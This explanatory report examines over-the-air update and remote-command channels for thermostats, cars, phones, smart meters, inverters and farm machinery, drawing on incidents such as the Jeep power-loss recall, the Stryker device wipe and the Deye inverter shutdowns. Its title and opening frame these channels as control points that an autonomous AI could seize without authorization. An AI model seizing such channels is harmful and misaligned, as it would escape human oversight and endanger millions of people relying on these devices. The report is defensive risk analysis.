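# Over-the-air update channels as control points that an autonomous AI could seize

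## How devices receive updates and commands from their makers

An over-the-air update is new software that a maker sends to a device over a network, without a technician present. Phones, cars, thermostats, electricity meters and industrial controllers can all receive software this way. The update channel is the whole path the software takes, from the maker's build system (the computers that turn source code into a finished file) to the program that installs it on the device. The devices that one channel can reach form a fleet. A fleet may include millions of devices, even though the maker runs it from a few central systems.

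An over-the-air update channel is a control point, meaning a system or key whose holder can change the behaviour of many devices at once. The holder is normally the maker. This matters for AI safety because an autonomous AI, one that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each step, might take control of such a channel without authorization. How serious that would be depends on how an update travels and what the device checks when it receives one.

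### An update from source code to installation

Suppose a company has sold a million thermostats, and one of its engineers has fixed a fault in the heating schedule. Makers deliver such fixes in different ways, but *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes a general pattern for small connected devices. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the document as information for designers, not as a binding standard.

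The engineer writes source code as text, which the thermostat's chip cannot run, so the build system first translates it into firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. On a small device, a single file called the firmware image often contains all the software, so a one-line correction can mean replacing all of it. The company also writes a manifest, which someone then has to sign. This short file lists which models the image suits, where to fetch it, where to store it, and where it falls in the sequence of versions.

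Signing firmware starts with a hash function, which takes a file of any length and computes a short value, called a digest, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, or find a file that produces a given digest. Changing even one character of the firmware will almost certainly change the digest.

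A digest does not show who made a file, because anyone can compute one. To prove that a file is its own, the company generates two matching numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it puts into every thermostat at the factory. The company uses the private key to turn a file's digest into a signature. A thermostat can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits the file, but neither the thermostat nor anyone who takes it apart can use that key to produce a new signature.

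Code signing applies such signatures to software, so that a device can check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides the work among a developer, who submits the code, a signer, who guards the private key and confirms that the developer had the right to request a signature, and a verifier, which here is a program on the thermostat. This protection depends on the signer keeping the private key safe. Uptane, a project that designs update security for cars, describes a lone signing key as a single point of failure, since anyone who obtains it has full control of every component that accepts updates. Makers can avoid this by dividing the signing power among several keys.

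Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. If a device's signature-checking code sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, the device cannot switch to a stronger signature scheme. For such code, Moran and colleagues had already recommended schemes that should withstand quantum computers.

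Once the manifest is signed, the company uploads both files to a firmware server. In the design by Moran and colleagues, the engineers then hand the firmware to the device operator, who runs the fleet day to day and decides whether to release the update. At a thermostat company, the engineers and the operator may be departments of the same firm. A status tracker, a program that runs partly on a server and partly on the device, then notifies the thermostats. Either each thermostat checks for updates at intervals, or the server notifies the eligible devices, which is quicker.

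The thermostat can fetch the manifest before the much larger image, and it checks the manifest first. It confirms that the signature matches a public key the device already trusts, that the key's owner has permission to make this change, that the file suits this model, and that the file is newer than the version now running. The last check is needed because an old image still carries a valid signature and may contain a flaw that the maker has since repaired.

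If the answers are satisfactory, the thermostat downloads the image, verifies it, writes it to storage and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first after every restart, verifies the image again before starting it. If the new firmware is invalid, the bootloader needs either the previous image, which some devices keep as a spare, or a way to obtain another. Finally, the thermostat reports its new version to the status tracker, so the operator knows which devices have the update and which still need it.

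Updating a car is more complicated because it contains many small computers from different suppliers. In Uptane's design, the car first sends a signed list of the software on all of them. A server chooses what each one should install, and a better-equipped computer in the car downloads the files and passes them to the others. A failed installation is also more serious in a car. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019) observe in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* that the car may not drive, whereas a phone is hardly affected when one application fails to update properly.

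Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Remote code execution means running one's own program on someone else's machine, which intruders usually hope to achieve by finding a flaw. An update channel is designed to allow this for anyone who can pass its checks.

### How remote commands differ from updates

Makers and operators also send remote commands, such as lock, wipe or disconnect, which make a device act at once without changing its software. Industrial plants used remote commands long before thermostats did. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) describes control centres that send commands to distant machines and receive readings about their condition, as ground stations do with spacecraft.

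An update can change what a device is able to do, while a command uses an ability the device already has. If the firmware accepts target temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees, a command can only pick a number in that range, but an update can change the range or add a new command. Authority over updates therefore tends to include authority over commands, but not the reverse. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because the update architecture that Moran and colleagues describe can also deliver settings and keys, and a changed setting may alter a device's behaviour as much as new code would.

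Household thermostats already take commands on a large scale. St. John, in *As utility costs rise, can ‘background’ smart thermostats offer relief?*, reports that about 5 million customers in the United States have agreed to let one company, Renew Home, adjust their temperature settings through the day to avoid expensive hours or use cleaner electricity. In six tests with an Arizona utility in August and September 2025, the company shifted the electricity use of about 28,500 homes. The adjustments are meant to be barely noticeable, and residents can leave the program at any time.

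### Four properties of a control point

Control points differ a good deal in how much power they give. Four properties describe most of the difference: reach, authority, speed and reversibility. The imaginary company with a million thermostats can illustrate all four.

Reach is the number of devices that the holder can affect. The thermostat company can reach at most a million thermostats, and fewer on any given day, because some are offline and others are models that are incompatible with the new file. Reach may also differ between commands and updates. A household that never joined an energy scheme still receives firmware, but not that scheme's temperature commands. A maker can also stage a release by sending it to only some devices at first. Google's update history for its Nest thermostats lists a version that went to European devices and a limited number in the United States and Canada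 in December 2015, and to every Nest thermostat the following month.

Authority is the range of things the holder can change. The thermostat company can use commands to change the target temperature within limits that the firmware sets. It can use updates to rewrite those limits, the display, the network settings and even the program that decides which future updates to accept. Hardware still limits what updates can do, because firmware cannot operate a part that the thermostat has no wire to.

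The delay between a decision by whoever controls the channel and its effect is the time others have to notice and object. Commands are fast. Renew Home says it can call on its combined homes within five minutes. An update takes longer because each device must receive notice of it, download it, check it and wait for a suitable time to restart. A battery-powered device may also have to limit the energy it uses for these steps.

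Reversibility is how easily somebody can undo the change. A temperature command is easy to reverse because the owner can turn the dial, and Google notes that Nest customers can adjust the temperature at any time during a utility's intervention. It is harder to judge how easily an update can be undone. In December 2015 Nest, which Google owned, sent out faulty firmware. According to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016), the fault did not show for about two weeks. Thermostats then drained their batteries, stopped responding and in some homes left the heating off. Nest issued an automatic update to correct the fault, and expected it to help the "vast majority" of affected customers, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016). The technology site 9to5Google reports that, by Nest's own figure, the problem was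 fixed for 99.5 percent of users. It also describes a nine-step procedure for customers whose thermostats had failed, which included taking the device off the wall and connecting it to a computer.

Nest's faulty update was an ordinary mistake, not an attack. It was easy to reverse in most homes and laborious in others, depending on whether the thermostat could still receive a file. In a fleet of a million, the half of one percent still not repaired would be 5,000 households with a dead thermostat in January. Remote industrial equipment and spacecraft can fare worse, and Ellis and colleagues warn that a failed update may permanently disable some of such a machine's functions. Nest also had the advantage of still controlling the channel through which it had sent the faulty version, so it could send the repair the same way.

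### Why makers keep the channel

Makers keep update channels despite the risk of misuse because software contains flaws that are discovered after sale, and intruders exploit those left unfixed. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist on Uptane's steering committee, says that "old software is vulnerable software". Many small devices have no screen on which to ask for consent, and they go years without anyone looking at them. Moran and colleagues conclude that makers can fix flaws in large numbers of these devices only if updates are automatic, with no person involved at the device.

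In the traditional procedure for updating a car's software, as Halder and colleagues describe it, the owner brings the car to a service centre and a mechanic loads the new software with dedicated tools. Their survey lists recalls of 350,000 Hondas for a fault in the parking-brake software and of 4.3 million General Motors cars for a software fault that could stop the airbags from deploying. Over-the-air updates save owners the visit, but at least in the United States, a safety defect repaired this way can still count as a recall. Halder and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that over-the-air updates would have avoided these recalls altogether.

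Over-the-air repairs can still save many trips to dealers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment. That year, according to the motoring site Carscoops, Ford's recalls sent 4.8 million customers to dealers, while Tesla resolved 99.2 percent of its recalls by update. Recalls that require a visit also leave some cars unrepaired because some owners never bring them in. NHTSA aims for a 100 percent repair rate for every recall, and its officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they see a growing number of recalls that makers can repair over the air.

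Google's oldest Nest thermostats are a small example of what happens when a maker gives up its channel. On October 25, 2025, according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, the company disconnected them from its apps and stopped sending them software, including security updates. Owners can still set the temperature on the device itself, but they can't control it remotely through the apps. The thermostats also lost an emergency shut-off that worked through a connection to Nest's smoke alarms. Any flaw discovered after support ended will remain until the owner buys a new thermostat.

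Most makers therefore keep the channel and try to restrict who can use it. They assume that whoever approves an update is acting for them. But a thermostat checks only a signature, a model and a version number, and none of these shows whether the approval came from an employee, an intruder or another piece of software, such as an AI acting without authorization.

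## What makers can change or switch off in cars and phones

Car and phone makers run the same kind of update channel as thermostat makers, but more is at stake. A faulty thermostat update can leave a house cold, whereas a car can lose power in traffic and a phone holds its owner's messages, photographs and bank logins. How much of each device the maker can access through this channel depends on the device's design.

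### Which parts of a car an update can reach

A car has many small computers that control parts such as the brakes, battery, motor, airbags and screen. They exchange short messages over shared wiring, and one of them, the telematics unit, connects the car to the mobile network. New software can reach the others through a main computer, as in Uptane's design, but only if the maker built them to accept it. Over-the-air updates can change the brake software in some cars, but little more than the maps and entertainment system in others.

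US recalls are a good public record of what carmakers can change over the air, because a maker must describe each defect and its repair to NHTSA. Tesla has used over-the-air recalls to enlarge the lettering on dashboard warning lights and to add checks on drivers who use its Autosteer steering assistance. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists about 2.2 million cars in the first recall and 2 million in the second.

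In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 electric and plug-in hybrid cars that could completely lose the ability to brake while going downhill, and it repaired them with an over-the-air software update. NHTSA said one serious incident had already happened and been captured on video. Volvo had introduced the faulty software in April through dealers only, according to CBT News, which covers the car trade. But the over-the-air channel that delivered the repair can also deliver faulty braking software.

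In 2025, US recalls with a full or partial over-the-air remedy covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15 percent of the 29.3 million recalled. In 2024, they covered 6.8 million, about 23 percent. Most of the drop came from Tesla, whose total fell from 5.1 million to under 700,000. Ford accounted for more than half of the 2025 figure.

A Ford recall in February 2026 was almost as large as the 2025 total. It covered 4,381,878 trucks, vans and sport utility vehicles with a computer that could stop communicating when the vehicle started. A trailer would then lose its brake lights and turn signals, and with some versions of the computer, its brakes as well. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026), Ford estimated that 1 percent of the vehicles had the defect and said it knew of no accidents, but it planned to send new software to all the recalled vehicles. Ford (2026) said that most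 could receive it from March 17, and the rest by May.

Telematics services carry remote commands as well as updates. A driver's phone app can typically lock the doors, start the heating or find the car on a map. General Motors' OnStar service can slow a stolen car at police request, or stop it from restarting. Fleet operators can see much more. Yutong (2025), a Chinese bus maker, advertises a service that tracks each bus's location and remotely monitors more than 100 measurements.

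### How a Jeep update cut power to moving cars

On October 10, 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air update for Uconnect, the car's entertainment and communications system. Some of them then reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving in online posts, according to *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*, an article on the car-sales site Cars.com.

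Jeep's maker explained the fault a week later in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The new software could interrupt communication between the telematics unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. The drive computer might then reset, and if that happened on the road, the car could lose power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 cars.

The company opened an investigation on October 14. NHTSA called the same day to report more than 200 complaints, and Canada's regulator wrote with seven more. Two days later the company declared a safety defect. It knew of no accidents or injuries. By then it had prevented further losses of power with what it called "an update to the backend policy", apparently a change on its own servers. A permanent repair took much longer, and in February 2026 NHTSA still listed the recall as having none.

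The incident shows that an over-the-air update can cut a moving car's power. Nobody intended to stop these cars, so it provides little evidence of how easily an intruder could do it. The engineers had changed only the communications software, but the drive failed because the communications and drive computers exchange messages. A maker that keeps its drive computer off the update channel may therefore have less protection than it expects.

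### Ruter's test of a Chinese bus

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, wanted to know whether a maker could deliberately stop a bus. In 2025 it took two electric buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, into a space inside a mountain where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes two scenarios that the testers examined, one in which the cameras send pictures out of the bus and one in which somebody outside interferes with how it runs.

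The VDL bus in the test cannot receive over-the-air updates. A mechanic has to connect to it physically, according to the news site ScandAsia. Yutong, by contrast, had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics through the mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card. This included access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it inoperable. Yutong could not watch the passengers, because the cameras had no internet connection. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz, a small trade site.

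Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and only to comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. It also said only local operators manage remote features such as warming the cabin before a journey.

These accounts conflict on whether the connection reaches the power system. Ruter's is stronger on that point because its testers examined an actual bus, although Ruter does not report that they stopped one remotely, or that Yutong ever had. Yutong's assurance about approval may well be true, but it describes how the company uses its access, and an intruder who controlled its servers might not ask the operator first. Ruter also reports that experts had found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other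 companies use. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but the buses' security depended on that provider as well as on Yutong.

The bus turned out to be fairly easy to protect. Its systems are only loosely connected to each other, and all data entering or leaving the bus passes through a single point, so Ruter can disconnect it from outside networks. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect an update before the bus receives it. It expects this to become harder as makers add driver assistance and connect the systems more closely. Ruter has met Norway's transport ministry, which is considering rules for vehicle software, as are other governments.

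### Malware that came through a car's own updater

In June 2026 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found criminals using an update channel for cars to install malware on head units. These are the dashboard computers that handle music and navigation and sometimes control a few of the car's other functions. Some are installed at the factory, and others are added later by owners. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* calls this the first documented case of malware reaching head units by a route specific to them.

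The affected units ran software from DoFun, a Chinese supplier. An updater on each unit installed apps on instructions from DoFun's servers, including apps the unit had never had before. The attackers used it to install an app with no icon or screen, so drivers were not asked to approve it and were unlikely to notice it. Kaspersky does not explain how the attackers gained the ability to send instructions through DoFun's system.

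The malware made money by generating false ad views and by turning head units into a proxy botnet, a network of hijacked devices through which paying customers route their internet traffic to hide its origin. Kaspersky attributes the campaign with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which it links to an earlier botnet of Android devices called BADBOX. According to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road*, the likely effects for drivers were a slower screen and connection.

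Kaspersky has published no count of infected units. DoFun says on its website that it has more than 30 million vehicle owners as users, but that is its own estimate of its whole customer base. eSecurity Planet's *Android Car Systems Infected With Malware Through Software Updates* points out that the problem affected particular head units, not Android-powered vehicles in general or Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Some of the web addresses that delivered the malware contain dates, the earliest in November 2024, so the campaign may have run for a year and a half before anyone noticed.

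ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the malware's purpose is fraud and proxy traffic "rather than direct vehicle control". Kaspersky reports no effect on steering, brakes or power. But the malware could download and run more code, so the attackers could have done more with the head units than they did. Kaspersky (2026) informed DoFun, which says it has fixed the problem. The fix should prevent new infections, but it may not remove the malware from units that already have it.

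### How a few companies update billions of phones

A phone's update channel can change nearly all of its software, from the operating system to the code that runs its radio. On the iPhone, Apple alone decides which system software can run. Before installing a new version, the phone sends an Apple server digests of the new files, its chip's ID number and a fresh random number. If Apple still allows that version, the server signs an approval that works only on that phone and only for that installation. Apple can therefore stop new installations of an old version by refusing to sign it. Apple reported 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, including computers, tablets and watches.

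Android divides this power among more companies. Google writes the core system and gives it to phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi, which adapt it and sign the versions for their own phones. Google signs complete systems only for its own Pixel phones, but it can update parts of the system directly on most Android phones sold outside China. Google said in 2021 that more than 3 billion Android devices were in use.

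App stores are another route into the phone. An app can normally use only the data and functions that the owner permits, so a bad app update can do less than a bad system update. But since 2021, Google has required developers who publish a new Android app in its store to let it hold the key that signs the app for users. Many apps from unrelated companies therefore depend on how well Google guards its keys. Google can also remove apps from phones remotely. It did so in March 2011, after attackers put malicious apps in its store, and sent the affected phones an update to undo the damage.

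### The FBI's demand for Apple's signature

In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The FBI had one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5C owned by the county government, but didn't have the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Different system software could remove that limit, but an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed.

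On February 16 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. The FBI wanted a version of the operating system that would not erase the data or impose delays between passcode guesses, and would let a computer enter the guesses. The order allowed Apple to tie this version to the one phone through the phone's identity numbers, and to keep the software on Apple's premises.

Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in an open letter that once such software existed, someone could use it again on other phones. Apple's lawyers argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, on which the government relied, did not let a court force a company to write software that weakened its own products. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors replied that their request covered a single phone, and that any difficulty came from Apple's decision to make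 its phones accept only software it had signed. In a March filing, they mentioned that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would mean less work for its programmers.

No higher court decided the question. In a New York case, another magistrate judge ruled on February 29 that the same law did not give the government this power. On March 28 the government dropped its California demand because an outside party had helped the FBI open the phone.

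When the FBI went to court, Apple had not lost its key and the phone's checks had no known flaw that the FBI could use, so the government tried to compel the one company that could pass those checks. A signature for one phone would not work on another, which partly answered Cook's worry about reuse, but Apple could have signed again for the next phone under another court order. Dividing the signing power among several keys, as Uptane recommends, would not have helped much if one company held them all. A court order is also an unusually visible form of pressure. Apple could publish and contest it, but a company may be unable to do that with a secret order, and an employee may be unwilling to do it when threatened.

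### Remote wiping by employers

Owners can also lock or erase a lost phone remotely through Apple's or Google's location service, and employers can do the same to phones and laptops through device-management software. An administrator chooses the devices on a web page, and each one carries out the command when it next connects. A wipe usually erases everything on a phone that the employer owns. For an employee's own phone, Apple and Google both offer a setup that lets the employer delete only the work data, but not every company uses it.

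Attackers appear to have remotely wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, on March 11, 2026. The first reports came from anonymous sources. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, cited a source who said the attackers had issued the wipe through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. It also reported an employee's claim that the attack had erased personal phones that had Microsoft's Outlook email app.

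Official statements support the general account. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited Stryker in an alert about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software. It urged companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the attackers had abused Stryker's Intune system to wipe thousands of company devices. The often-repeated figure of 80,000 is less certain, because neither Stryker's statements to customers nor CISA's alert confirms it. Ginter's *80K Stryker Devices Wiped Following Iran-Attributed Attack* links to the news site BleepingComputer for the figure.

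Accounts also differ on whether the attack involved malware. The Justice Department, which did not name the victim, called it a "destructive malware attack" and said a website run by Iran's intelligence ministry had claimed responsibility. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no malware. The company later said the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide its activity, but the file could not spread. The use of malware is compatible with a wipe through Intune, because an intruder can use malware to stay hidden and the ordinary wipe command to do the damage.

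The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed personalized implants. Stryker's products kept working. The company said its hospital beds, defibrillators and surgical systems did not depend on the Microsoft systems the intruder had entered. Stryker and outside experts removed the intruder and regained access. Stryker had controlled both its employees' devices and its customers', and the separation between them kept the attack from reaching the equipment used on patients.

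### Cars and phones compared

Phone makers can update far more devices than car makers can. Apple can send software to hundreds of times as many devices as the number of vehicles Ford recalled in February 2026, while the largest car makers have fleets in the millions or tens of millions. An update file for one car model also seldom works on another, and some vehicles, like Ruter's VDL bus, have no update channel. An employer's management system reaches fewer devices than a phone or car maker's channel, but it can still be used to halt a multinational company, as Stryker's losses show.

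Phones and cars differ most in what an update can control. A phone update can change almost everything the phone does and expose almost everything its owner keeps on it, but it can move only tiny parts, such as the vibration motor. A car update may reach only some of the car's computers, but if one of them controls the brakes or the drive, or can disturb a computer that does, a fault can injure people other than the owner.

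Commands work quickly on both cars and phones, but updates depend partly on owners. Phones can install new software overnight while they charge. Cars generally have to be parked, and some wait for the driver's consent. About 1,000 of the 11,469 Volvos with the braking fault still lacked the repair on July 15, more than a month after the recall, even though Volvo had told owners not to drive until they had it. A harmful update would face the same delay unless its sender could start the installation without the owner.

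Broken software is usually easier to repair on a phone than in a car, because the phone's owner can connect it to a computer and reinstall the system. Erased photos and messages can be recovered only if a backup exists. Jeep's maker stopped the power losses within days with a change on its servers, but a car whose main computer cannot start may have to be towed to a dealer. Organizations recover more slowly than single devices. Stryker was still restoring its ordering and shipping systems twelve days after the attack.

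## Remote control of electricity meters and industrial equipment

An electricity meter contains far less software than a car or a phone, but many newer meters have a switch that can cut off a home's power. Solar inverters, wind turbines, harvesters and factory controllers can also be controlled remotely, often by their manufacturers. Much of this equipment stays in use for decades, and people who never bought any of it may depend on it for light and heat.

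### Why suppliers wanted a switch in the meter

An older meter adds up the electricity a home uses, and somebody reads the total from time to time. A smart meter records the electricity used in each short period, typically half an hour, and sends the readings to the energy supplier over a network. It can also receive new prices, so a supplier can charge more in the early evening, when demand is highest, and less at night. Governments hope this will get people to use less energy, or use it when wind and sunshine are plentiful.

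None of this requires a switch. Suppliers wanted one mainly because some customers don't pay their bills, according to *Smart meter security* (2011), by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria. With an older meter, the supplier had to get a court order and send a team to fit a prepayment meter, which provides electricity only while the customer has credit. A supplier can turn a smart meter into a prepayment meter with a remote command, and the switch then cuts off the electricity when the credit runs out.

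Prepayment had already cut the cost of collecting payments in South Africa from about 10 percent of turnover to about 5 percent. Households that switched to it also used about 10 percent less electricity. That helps a country short of power but reduces electricity sales, so suppliers generally prefer to keep prosperous customers on monthly bills.

Anderson and Fuloria's earlier paper, *Who controls the off switch?*, lists two other uses for the switch (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2010, *Security Vulnerabilities of Smart Electricity Meters*). Customers can accept occasional interruptions in return for a lower price, and in a shortage the industry can use the meters to rotate power cuts among homes.

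### How a command reaches a British meter

In the United States, the local utility, which also owns the wires, usually sends the disconnection command. In Britain, the command comes from the supplier, the company that bills the customer. A household can switch to a competing supplier without changing its meter. If each supplier ran its own network, the meter would have to move to another network with every switch. Britain therefore licensed one central business, the Data Communications Company (DCC), to carry messages between all the suppliers and the meters.

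The DCC delivers the commands, but suppliers decide which homes to disconnect. A supplier first asks the DCC to convert a command into the meter's format, then checks the result and signs it with its own private key. The DCC adds its own cryptographic code and sends the command to the meter, which checks both the signature and the code before acting. Neither the DCC nor a supplier can therefore disconnect a home alone. The DCC also limits how many disconnection commands it will pass on in a given time.

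New firmware follows a similar path. The meter's maker signs the file, the supplier sends it through the DCC, and the meter stores it until the supplier sends a separate signed command to activate it. A thermostat maker may hold all of these powers itself, whereas an intruder at any one of the three companies in the British system would still lack powers that the other two hold. An intruder at a large supplier could nevertheless do a good deal of harm within the DCC's limits.

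The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports about 40 million smart meters in homes and small businesses, of which 37.2 million were communicating with their suppliers. These figures include both gas and electricity meters, so many homes appear twice. Three quarters of homes had a smart electricity meter.

### Who gains from the switch and who bears the risk

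Anderson and Fuloria's main argument is economic. A supplier that can disable any meter remotely saves the cost of court orders and home visits. If someone else takes control of the switches, most of the loss falls on households without power, businesses that have to close, and a government that must deal with the emergency, none of whom had a say in the matter. The supplier therefore has good reason to want the switch but too little incentive to pay for protecting it.

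They expected the possible attackers to include foreign states, activists and organized criminals. They pointed out that countries at war often try to cut off an enemy's electricity by bombing, and that a remote switch in every home might let them do it without aircraft. They also warned that attackers could misuse a meter's update mechanism and billing functions, as well as the keys that authorize disconnection.

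Recovery would be slow if the meters no longer accepted commands. Anderson and Fuloria thought a government would probably let any competent electrician bypass dead meters, while the industry spent a year or more visiting homes to replace them or give them new keys. In Soweto, South Africa, a design fault that let customers obtain free credit forced the industry to replace 55,000 meters by hand. Anderson and Fuloria estimated that recovering 100 million European meters would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years.

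Recent British figures suggest that the five-year estimate was not too pessimistic. Large suppliers fitted 1.07 million meters in homes between April and June 2026, and just over half of these replaced smart meters that had worn out or needed newer communications equipment. At that pace, replacing all 39 million of the suppliers' household smart meters would take about nine years, even if the installers did no other work. An emergency would presumably bring in more installers, but they would need training.

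A supplier has some incentive to secure its meters, because it cannot sell electricity through a disabled one. But a day without power costs a household or a factory much more than the price of the electricity it would have bought, while the supplier loses only its margin on that electricity. A supplier that considered only its own losses would therefore still spend too little on security.

Regulation can correct this, and Britain's division of authority between suppliers and the DCC is one attempt. Anderson and Fuloria doubted that security rules would work well, because companies adapt to them in unhelpful ways. When American regulators imposed security duties on power stations that could restart without help from the grid, some owners removed the diesel generators that made this possible, which exempted their stations but made the grid harder to restart after a blackout. No intruder is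 publicly known to have disconnected homes on a large scale through smart meters, so it is hard to say how well the British rules would work against such an attack.

### Equipment that stays connected to its maker

Solar panels produce direct current, while homes and the grid use alternating current. An inverter converts one to the other and controls how much power to send out. Many home inverters connect to the maker's servers through the owner's internet service. The owner can check the day's output on a phone, and the maker can diagnose faults, change settings and install new firmware.

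This access can include the ability to turn an inverter off. Christoph Podewils, who heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told the German broadcaster DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". The council's members compete with Chinese makers, so he has a stake in the issue, but his remark covers European companies too. Remote shutdown also has ordinary uses, such as protecting people or the grid during a fault.

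Large solar plants are often better isolated from inverter makers than homes are. Utilities typically install firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China, according to a 2025 Reuters report reprinted by The Watch, a US military magazine. Two unnamed people cited in the report said American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which might provide a way around a firewall. They named no makers and gave no numbers, and the US government had not publicly confirmed the claim.

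Makers of other industrial equipment keep similar connections to their machines. Wind turbine makers often sell maintenance contracts with their turbines, and their staff can monitor the turbines from a control room, restart them after a minor fault or stop them before a serious one. Tractors and harvesters report their location and engine condition to the maker and dealer. Factory controllers, the small computers that run motors and open valves, can send readings to a maker's cloud service, but many plants keep the controllers off outside networks and install new firmware only when production stops for maintenance.

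Old equipment makes these systems harder to secure. Anderson and Fuloria write that power companies own equipment that lasts for decades. Its designers often assumed a closed network, and the messages it exchanges may carry no proof of who sent them. Adding signatures later is not always possible. One standards body proposed signing the messages exchanged between devices inside a substation. Some of these messages must arrive within four milliseconds, but creating and checking a signature took tens of milliseconds on ordinary hardware in 2011.

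A public key that a maker installs in a controller today may still determine which files the controller accepts in twenty years. The maker has to keep the matching private key secret for all that time, as its staff and perhaps its ownership change. The maker can send out a new key, but a controller that has been offline, or whose owner refuses updates for fear of stopping production, will keep accepting files signed with the old one.

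### Inverters that stopped in November 2024

In mid-November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working, and their screens showed a message to contact the dealer. The inverters came from Deye, a Chinese company that also makes hardware and software for the American brand Sol-Ark.

Deye denied that it had turned the inverters off remotely. It told the German technology site heise online, in *Photovoltaics*, that the inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display the message when the check fails. Deye's contracts forbid distributors to sell models that lack an American safety certificate in the United States. The company said that "a few inverters" were affected, all in the United States. Sol-Ark said that the inverters were not sold under its brand and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

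Others describe the event as a deliberate shutdown. Just Security, an American law and policy site, says a Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled inverters across the country, apparently meaning this case. The German blog BornCity, in *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, reports that inverters in the UK and Pakistan were also disabled, which conflicts with Deye's account, and that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. There is no reliable public count of the inverters affected.

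If BornCity is right about the unconnected inverters, the shutdown depended on the network in some way. An employee may have sent a command, but an automatic check against a server could have produced the same result. The difference matters little to the owner, because in both cases Deye wrote the rule and the inverter enforced it after the sale. It matters more for security, because a company may guard a disconnection command closely but treat a list of authorized serial numbers as routine paperwork, even though changing that list can stop the same equipment.

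### Government limits on foreign inverters

Governments have since begun to restrict inverters whose makers they do not trust. Chinese companies supplied about 70 percent of Europe's inverters in recent years, according to an analysis published by Euronext, the stock exchange company. Lithuania has banned remote Chinese access to the systems that manage solar, wind and storage sites, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Under European Commission guidance from April 2026, EU-funded projects may not use inverters from "high-risk" countries. The restriction starts in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid and in April 2027 for the rest, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

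The United States went further in July 2026, when its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped approving new foreign-made inverters unless a security department makes an exception. It acted on a finding by national security officials that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". In August a second notice from the FCC (2026) limited the rule to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can have a remote connection. Officials had concluded that the failure of an off-grid inverter would have only local effects.

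The American rule leaves existing update channels open. Makers may still update the firmware of models the FCC had already approved, if the update protects consumers. The exception is sensible, because an inverter without security updates becomes easier to attack, but it also lets companies the officials distrust keep changing the inverters already on American roofs. Apart from the disputed Deye case, the evidence for the restrictions is mostly about what makers could do rather than what they have done.

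### Stolen farm machinery in Ukraine

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported on May 1 that some of it had travelled to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. People in Ukraine followed the journey using the machines' satellite positioning. The thieves could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

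CNN relied on an unnamed local source, and its account does not make clear whether the dealer or Deere sent the command. Locking the harvesters did not get them back to their owner. The source believed that the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and that they could sell the harvesters for parts even without bypassing it.

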